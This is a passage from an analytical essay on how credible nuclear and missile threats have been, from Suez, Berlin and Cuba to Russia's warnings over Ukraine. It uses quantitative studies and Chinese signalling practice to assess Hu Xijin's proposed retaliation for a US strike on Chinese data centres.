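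The timing let Moscow claim that its letters had stopped the war. But Bulganin never wrote that the Soviet Union would fire rockets, and his sentence about crushing the aggressors came straight after a proposal for joint action with the United States and other members of the United Nations. In *The Suez Crisis* (1957), CIA analysts called the wording "calculated ambiguity". A Soviet press officer later explained that "we" meant the Soviet Union and other UN members.

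The Soviet Union probably could not have carried out the threat at short notice. According to an American estimate of 5 November, carried in the CIA's *Current Intelligence Bulletin* (1956), it had a nuclear missile with a range of 800 nautical miles. That missile could hit Britain only from Eastern Europe, and Moscow did not station nuclear missiles in East Germany until the Berlin crisis two years later. The estimate also described an all-out attack on Britain or France as "highly unlikely". Eden told Parliament that he had considered sending the letter back, and he used his reply to attack Soviet conduct in Hungary, where Soviet troops were crushing an uprising. Downes and Glaser (2024), in *Compelling with the Bomb*, conclude that the British and French governments thought the threat was a bluff, and that research in Soviet records has since confirmed that it was.

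Historians usually attribute the ceasefire to American financial pressure. *Was Suez in 1956 the First Financial Crisis of the Twenty-First Century?* (Boughton, 2001) describes how the Bank of England was spending its dollars to hold the pound at $2.80. The Bank wanted to keep at least $2 billion in reserve because it thought markets would expect a devaluation if reserves fell below that level. The invasion turned a slow loss of reserves into a run on the pound. The United States opposed the invasion, and its Treasury secretary, George Humphrey, said help would come once Britain was "conforming to rather than defying the United Nations".

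On 6 November the British cabinet faced the Soviet rocket letters and the run on the pound at the same time, so the ceasefire alone does not show which mattered more. The decision to withdraw the troops is better evidence. Britain promised to pull out on 3 December, the day before Harold Macmillan, the chancellor, had to announce that reserves had fallen below $2 billion. Also on 3 December, George Humphrey, the US treasury secretary, proposed that Britain borrow $561 million from the International Monetary Fund at once, with another $739 million on call. By then the rocket letters were four weeks old. Moscow had also hinted on 10 November that Soviet "volunteers" might go to Egypt, but an editor of *Pravda* reportedly admitted in early December that this was a complete bluff.

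The letters might still have worked indirectly, by frightening Washington into pressing its allies harder. Maloney (2026) points out in *The Hungarian* that Washington had to interpret them without the hotline or the graded alert system of later crises. But on 2 November, three days before Bulganin wrote, the UN had passed an American resolution calling for a ceasefire and withdrawal. The letters can therefore at most have added urgency to existing American policy.

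Both targets relied more on nuclear weapons afterwards. France's decision to build a bomb became clearer after Suez, although *Le choix atomique de la France (1945-1958)* (Vaïsse, 1992) attributes the French programme more to competition among allies than to fear of an enemy. Britain cut its conventional forces in 1957, put nuclear deterrence at the centre of its defence policy, and agreed to host American missiles that could reach the Soviet Union.

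### Khrushchev's missile boasts

Khrushchev seems to have concluded from Suez that frightening claims could make up for missiles he did not yet have. The Soviet Union announced its first successful ICBM test in August 1957 and launched two satellites that autumn. In November 1958 Khrushchev gave the United States, Britain and France six months to withdraw their troops from West Berlin, and he later boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages.

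Many Americans believed him. Even before the ultimatum, Kennedy had warned of the "years of the gap", when Soviet missiles might destroy American bombers and missile bases in a surprise attack (*Remarks of Senator John F. Kennedy, in the Senate, August 14, 1958*). The intelligence agencies had little hard information and disagreed widely. *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), a declassified memorandum, lists their forecasts from the year before. The Army and Navy expected 50 Soviet ICBMs on launchers in mid-1961, the CIA 150 and the Air Force 200. Their forecasts for mid-1963 were 200, 400 and 700 respectively.

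The CIA (1975) credits photographs, intercepted communications and spies with closing the gap in American knowledge in late 1961. That September, the agencies cut their estimate of existing Soviet strength to between 10 and 25 intercontinental missile launchers but kept their earlier figures for medium-range missiles (Office of the Historian, *National Intelligence Estimate*, 1961). Khrushchev was therefore bluffing about how much damage he could do to the United States, but his threat to London, Paris and Bonn was real.

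Khrushchev backed his demands with nuclear tests. Downes and Glaser count more than twenty in the autumn of 1958 and about fifty in the autumn of 1961, a few months after he renewed the demands. But he also postponed his deadlines and finally dropped them, and he never signed the separate treaty with East Germany that would have forced the West to fight for access to Berlin or give it up. Downes and Glaser think that American officials judged his threats to be weak for this reason. Press, however, finds that Western leaders grew more worried as the Soviet arsenal expanded. Western troops stayed in Berlin, and Khrushchev settled for a wall, which stopped East Germans from leaving but required no concession from the West.

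The Kennedy administration then exposed the boast. Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy defence secretary, later told WGBH, a Boston broadcaster, that he and his colleagues had realised by February or March 1961 that the gap was in America's favour. When the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, mentioned this to reporters, it embarrassed the White House because Kennedy had campaigned on the missile gap. On 21 October Gilpatric set out American superiority in a speech approved by Kennedy, which Time reprinted in part in *Our Real Strength*. In another interview, the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Roswell Gilpatric, 1986*, he said that one purpose of the speech had been to influence Moscow over Berlin.

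By then the United States was building missiles far faster than the Soviet Union. Kennedy had accelerated the programmes in the spring of 1961 and did not reverse that decision when the estimates fell. By 1967 the country had 1,000 Minuteman missiles in silos and 656 Polaris missiles on submarines. Khrushchev had spent four years telling Americans that they were behind, but the Soviet Union ended up much further behind than when he started. His boasts were only part of the reason for the American build-up, since the armed services and Congress had long wanted more missiles.

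Exposing a bluff is risky because the bluffer may hurry to acquire the capability it claimed to have. Many historians think Khrushchev sent missiles to Cuba in 1962 partly to do this cheaply. The Soviet Union was also expanding its ICBM force at home. An American estimate from late 1963, published by the Office of the Historian, put the number of operational launchers at 105 to 120, all at complexes begun before December 1961. The humiliation in Cuba, a common explanation for the Soviet build-up, therefore cannot explain the decision to start those sites.

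### Kennedy's warning over Cuba

On 22 October 1962 Kennedy told Americans on television that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba, and demanded that it remove them. He also said that the United States would regard any nuclear missile launched from Cuba against any country in the Western Hemisphere as a Soviet attack on the United States, requiring "a full retaliatory response upon the Soviet Union". Kennedy was attempting compellence with the demand and deterrence with the warning, and the two had rather different results.

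American forces could certainly have carried out the warning, and Moscow had known since Gilpatric's speech that Washington understood its own advantage. Kennedy also held Khrushchev responsible in advance for any missile launched from Cuba, even if Fidel Castro or a disobedient Soviet officer was behind it. That gave Khrushchev a strong reason to keep the weapons under tight control. Kennedy got the outcome he wanted, since nobody fired a missile, but nothing suggests that Khrushchev had been planning to fire one, so it is impossible to say how much the warning contributed.

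Kennedy's warning was also narrow, covering only nuclear missiles. On 27 October a Soviet anti-aircraft crew shot down an American U-2 spy plane over Cuba and killed its pilot, on orders from officers on the island who did not have Moscow's approval. Kennedy's advisers had expected to bomb any battery that did this, but he decided to wait, and he could do so without contradicting anything he had said in public. A Chinese government that had adopted Hu's rule that any strike on a data centre means war would not have that freedom after an unauthorised or mistaken attack.

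Kennedy's demand succeeded, but it required both military measures and concessions. He raised the alert level of American forces twice, blockaded Cuba and prepared to invade. Downes and Glaser find that Khrushchev decided on 25 October to withdraw the missiles because he expected an American invasion to grow into nuclear war. News of the second alert had not yet reached Moscow. When it did, Khrushchev feared an imminent attack and asked only for a promise not to invade. When no attack followed, he thought he had time and also asked for the removal of American missiles from Turkey. Kennedy gave the promise publicly and agreed to remove the missiles in secret.

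Afterwards the two governments set up a direct line between their capitals, but Soviet leaders kept building missiles. In March 1963 the American *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–4–63* (Office of the Historian, 1963) described them as "far from willing to accept a position of strategic inferiority". By the end of the decade the Soviet Union had roughly caught up with the United States.

### Russia's threats over Ukraine

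When Vladimir Putin announced the invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022, he warned that any country that interfered would face consequences it had never seen in its history. Three days later he put Russia's nuclear forces on special alert. Western governments knew that Russia had the missiles, but they had to guess what would lead Putin to use them.

Western leaders acted cautiously. President Biden refused to send troops to Ukraine or enforce a no-fly zone, saying that a direct clash between NATO and Russia would be a third world war. He postponed and later cancelled a routine test of an American ICBM. In March 2022 the United States rejected a Polish plan to supply Ukraine with fighter jets, and that summer it sent rocket launchers only after Ukraine had promised not to fire them into Russia. Western tanks, cruise missiles and F-16 fighters arrived months or years after Ukraine had asked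 for them. Ukraine had to wait until November 2024 for permission to fire ATACMS, an American missile with a range of up to 300 kilometres, deep into Russia. Olaf Scholz left office as German chancellor in 2025 without sending Germany's Taurus cruise missile.

The alarm was greatest in the autumn of 2022, after Ukraine routed Russian forces near Kharkiv. On 21 September Putin called up reservists, promised to defend Russian territory by every available means and said he was not bluffing. He then declared four Ukrainian regions part of Russia. American newspapers reported that senior Russian officers had discussed when they might use a tactical nuclear weapon, and Biden spoke publicly of "Armageddon". William Burns, then director of the CIA, said in 2024 that there had been a genuine risk of nuclear use. Washington warned Moscow of catastrophic consequences, and the leaders of China and India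 signalled that they opposed using nuclear weapons.

In November 2022 the Russian army abandoned Kherson, the capital of one of the regions Putin had just annexed, and he did not use a nuclear weapon. He may never have meant to. The American and Chinese warnings may have deterred him, or the danger may have passed because his troops escaped across the Dnipro river instead of being trapped there. Nobody can rule out any of these explanations until the Russian archives open.

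Other Russian warnings were tested more clearly. In September 2024 Putin said that if Western countries let Ukraine fire their long-range missiles into Russia, they would be at war with Russia. Ukraine fired ATACMS missiles into Russia's Bryansk region on 19 November, and Putin signed a revised nuclear doctrine the same day. The previous version had allowed a nuclear reply to a conventional attack that threatened the existence of the state or hit sites vital to nuclear retaliation. According to the Ukrainian news site vlasti.net, summarising work by the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, the new version allows a nuclear reply to conventional attacks that threaten the territorial integrity of Russia or Belarus, and to reports that aircraft, cruise missiles or drones are crossing Russia's border in large numbers.

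Two days later Russia fired a new missile, the Oreshnik, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. The Oreshnik can carry nuclear warheads, but this one did not, and Moscow notified Washington about half an hour beforehand. This is the closest precedent for the conventional missile launch that Hu proposes. It did not start a nuclear war or stop the strikes. But Russia was firing at a country without nuclear weapons that it had been bombing for almost three years, not at the United States, which had supplied the ATACMS. A missile flying towards the United States would be far more dangerous, so the Dnipro launch is poor evidence that Hu's would be safe.

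Repeated use has also made the Oreshnik less shocking. Radio Svoboda, the Ukrainian service of Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty, reported that Russia had used it against Ukraine at least three times by June 2026, including twice that year. By the autumn, Ukraine was testing interceptors meant to stop it, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Tests Space-Interceptor Weapons to Stop Russia’s Oreshnik Missiles*.

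Ukraine has meanwhile attacked Russian territory for years. Its drones hit a base for nuclear-capable bombers in December 2022. In August 2024 its troops occupied part of the Kursk region, the first time foreign forces had seized Russian territory since the Second World War. In June 2025 Ukraine smuggled drones into Russia on lorries and damaged strategic bombers at several airfields, an attack that even the older doctrine might have treated as grounds for nuclear use. Russia responded with conventional missiles and drones.

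Online threats by Dmitry Medvedev, the deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council, led President Trump to announce a movement of submarines in 2025. On 23 November 2026, Medvedev wrote that the doctrine gave Russia a right and sometimes a duty to use every weapon it has. According to vlasti.net, he also conceded that Moscow had not yet seen a "direct necessity" to use nuclear weapons, although situations covered by the doctrine had already arisen. Critical Threats' *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, November 23, 2026* (2026) reports that Ukrainian naval drones sank a Russian corvette off Libya the day before his article appeared.

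People who think the threats worked point out that Western officials often cited fear of escalation when refusing Ukraine a weapon, and that each refusal gave Russia time to lay minefields, move aircraft out of range or replace its losses. Above all, they note that NATO has stayed out of the fighting. People who regard the threats as bluff point out that Ukraine eventually received nearly every type of weapon it had asked for, and that Russia did not respond by carrying out its worst threats.

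Both camps may overstate their case. Some delays had other causes, such as small American stocks of ATACMS and the time it takes to train pilots. Biden had also ruled out sending troops before the invasion, so Putin's threat of February 2022 cannot explain that decision by itself. Russia did not react to a weapon that arrived after eighteen months of hesitation, but it might have reacted to the same weapon in the first week. The slow pace may itself have kept the risk down. Russian threats probably bought time and helped to keep NATO armies out, but could not stop the supply of weapons or the attacks on Russia.

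Missile threats have also prompted a build-up among the countries they were meant to intimidate. YAC News' *NATO plans deep strikes on Russian bases and factories if attacked* (2026), citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that the alliance intends to hit bases, depots and arms factories inside Russia if Russia attacks it. European governments are hurrying to build the missiles for these strikes, most of which are due from 2027. Like Hu's proposal, NATO's plan would answer an attack with conventional strikes on the homeland of a nuclear power, but it comes from an alliance of governments, whereas Hu holds no office.

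### What happens when researchers count threats

Political scientists have tried to use data to look beyond individual cases. Todd Sechser, in *Militarized Compellent Threats*, noted that the most widely used datasets on international crises did not distinguish threats meant to deter from threats meant to compel, so he built a new one. Sechser and Fuhrmann (2013), in *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail*, used it to study more than 200 compellent threats between 1918 and 2001. They found that nuclear-armed states were no more successful than others.

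*The Limited Power of Nuclear Threats*, the Arms Control Association's review of Sechser and Fuhrmann's later book, reports that of 210 threats, those from nuclear-armed states succeeded 20 per cent of the time and those from other states 32 per cent. When nuclear states threatened opponents without nuclear weapons, the rate was 16 per cent. Sechser and Fuhrmann argue that this is because nuclear weapons are of little use for seizing territory, and using them would bring penalties far larger than most disputes are worth.

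Matthew Kroenig reached a different conclusion about crises between two nuclear-armed states. In his theory, the side that would suffer less in a nuclear war can accept a greater risk of one, so its opponent should give way first. In the abstract of his 2013 article, Kroenig reports that states with larger arsenals were more likely to win, based on 52 pairings of opponents. In a later version, *The Correlates of Nuclear Crisis Outcomes*, he estimates that these states were over ten times more likely to achieve their basic goals.

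Those 52 pairings come from only 20 crises, since a crisis with several participants appears in the data several times. Sechser and Fuhrmann pointed out in *Debating the Benefits of Nuclear Superiority, Part III*, a reply to Kroenig on Duck of Minerva, that the stronger and weaker sides had won at similar rates when each crisis was counted once. Kroenig had called his result "strong and unambiguous" in an earlier post on the same site. *Survivability Not Superiority*, by Higgins, Huff and Strezhnev, re-analysed Kroenig's data and found that an arsenal's ability to survive a first strike mattered more than its size. It also warned against drawing firm conclusions from so few cases, because the answer changed with the choice of statistical model.

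Much of the disagreement comes from what the researchers counted. Sechser and Fuhrmann counted demands that a state backed with force, while Kroenig counted victories in crises, which a state can win by defending itself. Downes and Glaser make the more basic objection that few of these cases involved a nuclear threat. They find one in only 12 per cent of the threats by nuclear states in Sechser and Fuhrmann's data, and in 17 per cent of Kroenig's cases. Sechser and Fuhrmann deliberately included the others to test the common belief that nuclear weapons give a state leverage even when nobody mentions them.

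Downes and Glaser therefore looked for every case since 1945 in which a state backed a demand for change with an open or implied nuclear threat, and found ten.

| Year | Threat by | Target | Demand | Success? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | United States | Japan | Surrender | Yes |
| 1956 | Soviet Union | Britain, France | Leave the Suez Canal area | No |
| 1958 | Soviet Union | United States, Britain, France | Leave West Berlin | No |
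| 1961 | Soviet Union | United States, Britain, France | Leave West Berlin | No |
| 1962 | United States | Soviet Union | Remove missiles from Cuba | Yes |
| June 1969 | Soviet Union | China | Return to border talks | No |
| August 1969 | Soviet Union | China | Return to border talks | Yes |
| October 1969 | United States | Soviet Union, North Vietnam | End the Vietnam War | No |
| 1973 | United States | Egypt | Drop a request for American and Soviet troops | No |
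| 2001–02 | India | Pakistan | Stop supporting terrorist groups | No |

The threats succeeded in three of ten cases, or 30 per cent, but this rate is only a rough guide because it depends on how individual cases are judged. It would fall to 20 per cent if the Cuban settlement were counted as a draw, and rise to 40 if the Soviet letters were credited with helping to end the Suez war.

In the revised version of *Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats*, Downes and Glaser (2026) argue that the outcome depends on whether the target expected the threat. Japan in 1945 did not know that the atomic bomb existed, and Khrushchev had hoped to finish installing his missiles before anyone noticed them. In such cases a large nuclear advantage can help the side making the threat, because the target has not yet taken it into account. A government that expects a nuclear threat and proceeds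 anyway has already accepted the danger, as in Fearon's argument, so the result depends on what each side does during the crisis. By this reasoning, an announcement like the one Hu wants would mostly affect officials who were still deciding whether to plan a strike.

*How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019), by Mark Bell and Julia Macdonald, gives another reason why the statistical results conflict. They argue that nuclear crises follow several different logics, so the average result of a study that pools them depends heavily on which cases it includes.

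### The threats that leave no trace

All these studies can miss successful threats. If a threat persuades a government not to attack, there may be no crisis or public statement for a researcher to count.

Suppose a state threatens to retaliate against anyone who bombs it, and 100 governments hear the threat. Eighty never considered attacking. Of the twenty that were tempted, the threat deters fifteen, and five attack anyway. The threat has therefore prevented fifteen of twenty attacks. But a list of crises would include only the five failures, while the state's generals might count all 95 governments that did not attack and call the policy 95 per cent effective.

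Compellent threats are easier to see because they contain a demand, but states choose which demands to make. A post on Duck of Minerva illustrates this with strong states that demand 90 per cent of whatever is in dispute and weak states that demand 30 per cent. If each group gets its way half the time, their success rates are the same, but the strong states win three times as much. Sechser and Fuhrmann's finding that nuclear states do no better than others could conceal a similar difference. They checked for this kind of selection and still found no nuclear advantage, but Kyle Beardsley, a reviewer in H-Diplo | ISSF's *Roundtable XI-15*, observed that ambitious or endangered states are more likely to build nuclear weapons. He also questioned how researchers decide which state is the "challenger" in a crisis. In Cuba it could be the Soviet Union, because Khrushchev sent the missiles, or the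 United States, because Kennedy demanded their removal.

Historians can sometimes learn why an attack did not happen from what officials said in private. American records from 1964, for example, show that fear of Chinese retaliation was one of several reasons the United States did not attack China's nuclear sites. If Beijing adopted a version of Hu's policy and no American strike followed, supporters would credit the policy, and critics would reply that Washington had never intended to attack. The disagreement might not be resolved until the archives were opened.

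### Defending a homeland and demanding concessions

Threats to extract concessions have a poor record, even when the state making them had real missiles. Khrushchev could have destroyed West Berlin and much of Western Europe, but the Western powers held out because they cared about the city and could see that he did not want a war over it. The successes after 1945 were modest or required concessions in return. Moscow got China to hold talks in 1969, and Kennedy had to trade away missiles in Turkey to get Soviet missiles out of Cuba.

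Threats to defend one's own territory look more successful, as expected, since the defender has more at stake and the attacker can comply by doing nothing. No nuclear-armed state has deliberately bombed the mainland of the United States, Russia or China since those countries acquired nuclear weapons. However, this is partly because no such state wanted to, so the record cannot be used to measure how much the threats contributed.

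The war in Ukraine shows that nuclear threats can fail to deter strikes even on a state's own territory. Russia had the largest nuclear arsenal in the world and changed its doctrine to reinforce its threats, yet Ukraine kept striking. Russia was already bombing Ukrainian cities every week, so Ukraine would have gained little safety by holding back. A nuclear response to a drone strike would also have been so disproportionate, and so damaging to Russia's relations with China and India, that Ukrainian leaders could reasonably doubt Russia would carry it out. Once the strikes had begun, Russia was trying to make Ukraine stop, which is compellence even when a state is defending its own territory.

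China is in a stronger position on each of these counts. The United States is not at war with it and has a great deal to lose. Hu's threat comes before any strike, and he proposes conventional retaliation, which would not break China's promise never to use nuclear weapons first. The record therefore gives some support to his belief that a Chinese threat could discourage an American attack. That support is stronger for the threat to regional bases than for the missile aimed at the American homeland. *Threading the Needle* (2025), a study of how to use conventional force against a nuclear rival, recommends preparing plans that respect geographic boundaries, and American strikes on data centres in mainland China would cross the most obvious one.

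The distinction between defence and extortion also depends on what each government regards as normal. In 1962 Khrushchev described his missiles as protection for Cuba, while Kennedy saw them as an intolerable change that the United States was entitled to reverse. A Chinese official would see a threat to retaliate if China's data centres were bombed as self-defence. An American who believed that those data centres were about to give China lasting dominance might see the same threat as a demand that the United States let that happen.

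## Who issues the threat, and how the other side reads it

Khrushchev, Kennedy and Putin could each have ordered the attacks they threatened, but Hu Xijin cannot. The Chinese state risks almost nothing from his threat, because officials can disown it by pointing out that he is a retired editor. But a government that wanted to see how Washington would react to a new policy, without committing itself, might let someone like Hu propose it first, which diplomats call floating a trial balloon. An American analyst cannot tell from the text whether Beijing has done this, since Hu would have written much the same words either way.

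What the analyst can learn from the post depends on how often people like Hu write such things when no policy lies behind them. Suppose, with invented figures, that the analyst starts with a 10 per cent suspicion that Beijing has secretly decided to answer a raid on its data centres with a missile fired at the American homeland. If Beijing has such a plan, there is a 90 per cent chance that a commentator will call for it in public. But nationalist commentators often call for retaliation, so the chance is 80 per cent even if there is no plan. After reading the post, the analyst should put the chance of a plan at:

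0.1 × 0.9 ÷ (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.8) ≈ 0.11

The estimate has hardly changed. Suppose the same threat appears instead in an editorial in *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's main newspaper, and the chance of this is 60 per cent if there is a plan but only 2 per cent if there is not. The estimate then rises to 77 per cent (0.06 ÷ 0.078), even if the words are identical.

### How Beijing gives official warnings

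Paul Godwin and Alice Miller, two American specialists on China, worked out which Chinese speakers deserve this kind of attention by tracing the warnings that China gave before its wars and during several crises over Taiwan (*China's Forbearance Has Limits*, 2013). They find that Beijing uses three channels in parallel, and that as a dispute worsens, higher-ranking people speak and the wording becomes sharper. The table gives their ranking for the years since Mao.

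| Authority | Leaders | Official protests | *People's Daily* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest | Party general secretary, president or premier | Government statement | Editorial |
| High | Politburo member or vice-premier | Foreign Ministry statement | Commentator article |
| Lower | Minister or head of a Central Committee department | Statement by a Foreign Ministry spokesperson | Observer article |
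| Lowest | Provincial party chief or governor | Comment at a Foreign Ministry briefing | Other specially marked commentary |

Beijing also has a set of stock phrases for hinting at force. In rising order of severity, it says that an opponent is "playing with fire", that China "cannot stand idly by" and that its "forbearance has limits". Godwin and Miller rank "if we are attacked, we will certainly counterattack" near the top of the list. Minor writers use the same phrases, so Godwin and Miller advise analysts to pay more attention to the authority of the source than to the wording.

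China's attack on Vietnam in February 1979 shows the pattern most clearly. In late July 1978, officials in two border regions protested that Vietnam was forcing ethnic Chinese across the frontier. A deputy foreign minister took up the complaint in August, and *People's Daily* published its first authoritative comment on 4 September. On 7 November the Foreign Ministry warned Hanoi not to mistake China's restraint for weakness. An editorial on 25 December, "Our Forbearance Is Limited", told the Vietnamese not to complain later that they had not been clearly warned. Godwin and Miller believe that Beijing had already decided on war. On 17 February the Chinese government declared that it was "forced to counterattack", and its troops crossed the border the same day.

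In 1950, Premier Zhou Enlai told the Indian ambassador, K. M. Panikkar, that China would intervene if American troops crossed into North Korea. American officials suspected a bluff, partly because they distrusted Panikkar, whom they thought too friendly to the communists. Chinese troops were fighting in Korea before the end of October. China also sent India protests and warnings for more than a year before attacking it in October 1962.

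Official warnings often end without a war. Godwin and Miller find the same pattern in China's response to the American war in Vietnam in the 1960s and in four disputes over Taiwan between 1991 and 2004. In 1999 Taiwan's president, Lee Teng-hui, described relations with the mainland as "special state-to-state". China's warnings that followed came from officials as senior as Jiang Zemin, the party's general secretary, and were the sharpest since the Cold War. They faded in mid-September, after President Clinton reassured Jiang and the United Nations rejected a proposal to seat Taiwan. Escalating warnings therefore show that Beijing takes a dispute seriously, but they are weaker evidence that it will fight.

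An analyst may learn more from the absence of such warnings than from their presence, because warnings came before all four of China's major uses of force. But the 1969 ambush on Zhenbao shows that an attack can still come as a surprise after months of public quarrelling. Godwin and Miller, writing in 2013, considered whether stronger armed forces would tempt Beijing to skip the warnings, but they expected it to keep giving them.

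The pattern takes time, which an American raid on data centres might not allow. Vietnam had almost seven months of notice. The United States would try to make a bombing raid against a suspected AGI breakthrough a surprise, so China would have to issue any warning meant to prevent it before a crisis began. The best argument for reading Hu's post as a trial balloon is that officials had a reason to speak early on the subject he raised and had not done so.

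Still, Hu's post ranks too low to appear on Godwin and Miller's scale, because he is not a leader and a user's post on a news site is neither an official protest nor a *People's Daily* article. But it is far more explicit than most official warnings. Chinese officials who want to hint at force may say that the other side "must bear responsibility for all of the consequences", whereas Hu names a type of missile, estimates its price and says which country it should hit.

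When Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, was about to visit Taiwan in the summer of 2022, the Chinese government's vague warnings were a better guide to its behaviour than Hu's specific one. Hu, who had already retired, wrote on Twitter that if American fighters escorted her plane, Chinese forces had the right to obstruct the aircraft and, if that failed, shoot them down. Xi Jinping told President Biden only that those who play with fire will perish by it, one of the mildest phrases on the list. A Foreign Ministry spokesperson added that the army would not sit idly by. Pelosi landed safely on 2 August, and China then held large exercises around Taiwan and fired missiles into the surrounding waters.

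### Whether media hawks speak for the leadership

Beijing might still use such commentators deliberately. Andrew Chubb, a researcher who studies Chinese foreign policy, examined the careers of the military officers who call for war on Chinese television, and what they had said about their own work. He concluded in China Brief (2013) that their main job was propaganda. He writes that foreign observers commonly see the officers as loudmouths without influence, as speaking for a faction pressing the leadership to be tougher, or as speaking for the army as a whole.

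The most famous of them, the retired major general Luo Yuan, had spent most of his career at a military research academy, but foreign newspapers tended to take him for a senior commander because of his rank. When the army banned its staff from online discussion in 2010, Luo immediately stopped writing his popular blogs. He later said that the role of the "rational hawk" must be "designed properly at the highest level". Dai Xu, an air force colonel who was even fiercer in public, told an audience at his old academy that thought had no limits "but propaganda is subject to discipline".

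Other Chinese insiders disliked the results. Wang Jisi, a prominent foreign policy scholar, complained of "reckless statements, made with no official authorization". A recently retired deputy regional commander wrote that military pundits were interfering with high-level decisions. Chubb interprets these complaints as friction between the propaganda system and other parts of the state. His evidence shows convincingly that the officers stop when their superiors tell them to, but less clearly that anyone tells them what to say. A leadership that lets several people make different threats can decide later which ones to repeat.

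Chubb's second article, *Propaganda as Policy?* in China Brief, argues that the hawks help Beijing to get its way without fighting. In April 2012, Chinese and Philippine ships faced each other at Scarborough Shoal, a disputed reef in the South China Sea. Luo appeared in the media almost daily and called for troops to occupy the shoal. *Global Times*, which Hu then edited, reported that its own poll showed nearly 80 per cent of Chinese people supported military retaliation for "provocation" there. A government-run website published Luo's call in English. The Philippine president, Benigno Aquino, publicly dismissed it as "a statement that lacks substance".

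The Philippine ships later left, and China kept control of the shoal. Chubb thinks the talk of war contributed to this outcome by making Beijing seem at risk of losing control of its public. But Beijing was also applying economic and diplomatic pressure, and he does not try to explain how Manila reached its decision. A target can publicly dismiss a hawk's threats and still give way, so Aquino's dismissal is poor evidence that the threats had no effect.

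Hu is a civilian, so Chubb's findings about officers apply to him only by analogy. Hu told the news site Quartz in 2016 that officials in the foreign and security ministries shared his newspaper's views but could not speak as freely. The authorities can evidently silence him too. He stopped posting for about three months in 2024 after he commented on economic policy, and press reports attributed this to an official ban. His post about data centres was still online the next morning, which suggests the censors tolerated it.

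Permission of this kind can carry information. In *Authoritarian Signaling, Mass Audiences, and Nationalist Protest in China* (2013), the political scientist Jessica Chen Weiss argues this about street protests, which are risky for an authoritarian government to allow and damaging to suppress. Beijing let crowds demonstrate after the Belgrade embassy bombing in 1999, but prevented protests in 2001 after an American spy plane collided with a Chinese fighter. A foreign government could reasonably infer that Beijing wanted the second crisis to end sooner. Leaving Hu's post online reveals much less, because the post could not turn into a riot and a censor could delete it at any moment.

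### What tough talk does to Chinese opinion

A threat such as Hu's could also constrain Chinese leaders if it led the public to expect retaliation. Weiss examined five surveys from 1998 to 2016, whose samples included nearly 2,600 urban adults, 358 members of the elite and 5,445 internet users. *How hawkish is the Chinese public?* (Kelley, 2019) reports that a majority supported higher military spending and even sending troops to recover disputed islands, and that young people, internet users and the elite were more hawkish than the rest. But Weiss said that support would drop by 20 per cent if the question made clear that sending troops would mean a fight.

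The loudest voices online may also mislead foreigners about Chinese opinion. Gueorguiev, in *Understanding Hawkishness in Chinese Public Opinion*, finds that people who answer surveys are less emotional about the United States than the Chinese internet suggests. Foreign wars also do not seem to change their views dramatically. In experiments with 4,008 people in 2022 and 3,193 in 2023, *Russian Invasion of Ukraine and Chinese Public Support for War* found that the invasion only modestly raised support for using force.

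Weiss and Allan Dafoe, another political scientist, tested how the Chinese government's words affect its approval among citizens. *Authoritarian Audiences, Rhetoric, and Propaganda in International Crises* reports two experiments in which Chinese citizens read about territorial and maritime disputes and then judged their government's performance. They disapproved more of inaction if the government had first explicitly threatened to use force. But vague threats raised approval even when the government didn't act on them. Approval also rose if the government recalled past injustice at the hands of foreign powers, or justified restraint by promising future success.

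Li and Chen (2018) found a similar penalty for empty threats in experiments with 5,375 Chinese adults. Their respondents worried about damage to China's international reputation. This is evidence that Fearon's audience costs can exist without elections, although it has the same limits as Tomz's American survey.

These results suggest why Beijing might prefer to leave explicit threats to Hu, a retired editor. If the government threatened to fire a missile at the American homeland and then did not, the public would hold it responsible. It can gain approval at little risk by talking vaguely about firm countermeasures. But if American bombs did hit a data centre, Chinese citizens might remember Hu's proposal and ask why the government was doing less.

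The raid itself would matter more. *Provocation, Public Opinion, and International Disputes* (Dafoe, Liu and colleagues, 2022) used two survey experiments and a comparison of opinion around the time of American naval patrols in the South China Sea. It found that people put more pressure on the Chinese government to respond when they saw an incident as a provocation. A patrol does no physical damage, so bombing a data centre in a mainland city would presumably anger far more people. The finding also gives Beijing reason to be careful in what it says about Stokes's report, because leaders who call a foreign act a provocation face more disapproval if they then take no tough action.

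Chinese leaders would still have ways to calm the public. *Can China Back Down?*, a survey experiment by Kai Quek and Alastair Iain Johnston, presented a hypothetical conflict with Japan. The results suggest leaders could make backing down more acceptable by threatening economic sanctions, accepting United Nations mediation or appealing to China's identity as a peaceful country. Such appeals would probably work less well after a deadly raid on the mainland than in a dispute over islands.

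Publicising Chinese anger can also backfire abroad. Asia Society's *Future Crises in the Indo-Pacific* describes the role of this anger in China's foreign policy as "apparently counterproductive" and recommends that governments discuss it with Beijing before a crisis. An experiment by Dafoe, Hatz and Zhang found strong evidence that provocation can make people more determined to fight, apparently because they care about honour, revenge and reputation. Americans who saw Hu's words as an insult or a dare might react the same way.

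### Three threats from uncertain speakers

During the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1995–96, Chas Freeman, a former senior Pentagon official, returned from Beijing and reported that a Chinese officer had told him Americans would not risk a nuclear exchange because they cared more about Los Angeles than about Taipei. Press reports later attributed the remark to Xiong Guangkai, a deputy chief of the general staff, and many Americans took it as a threat to destroy Los Angeles.

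In Freeman's fuller account, the officer was describing how Chinese missiles would deter American nuclear threats. The officer recalled that the United States had threatened China with nuclear weapons in the 1950s, when China could not hit back, and said the Americans would not do so again because China could now retaliate. Freeman insisted that the officer had not threatened to attack Los Angeles first. In March 1996 President Clinton sent two aircraft carrier groups towards Taiwan, so if the officer hoped to keep American forces away, he failed, but his claim about nuclear threats remained untested.

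Zhu Chenghu's statement in July 2005 is the closest match to Hu's. Zhu, a serving major general who taught at China's National Defence University, was speaking to foreign journalists in Beijing about a possible war over Taiwan. He said that if the Americans fired missiles and guided munitions at targets on Chinese territory, which he took to include Chinese ships and aircraft, China would have to respond with nuclear weapons. He added that China would prepare to lose every city east of Xi'an, and that the Americans should expect to lose hundreds of theirs.

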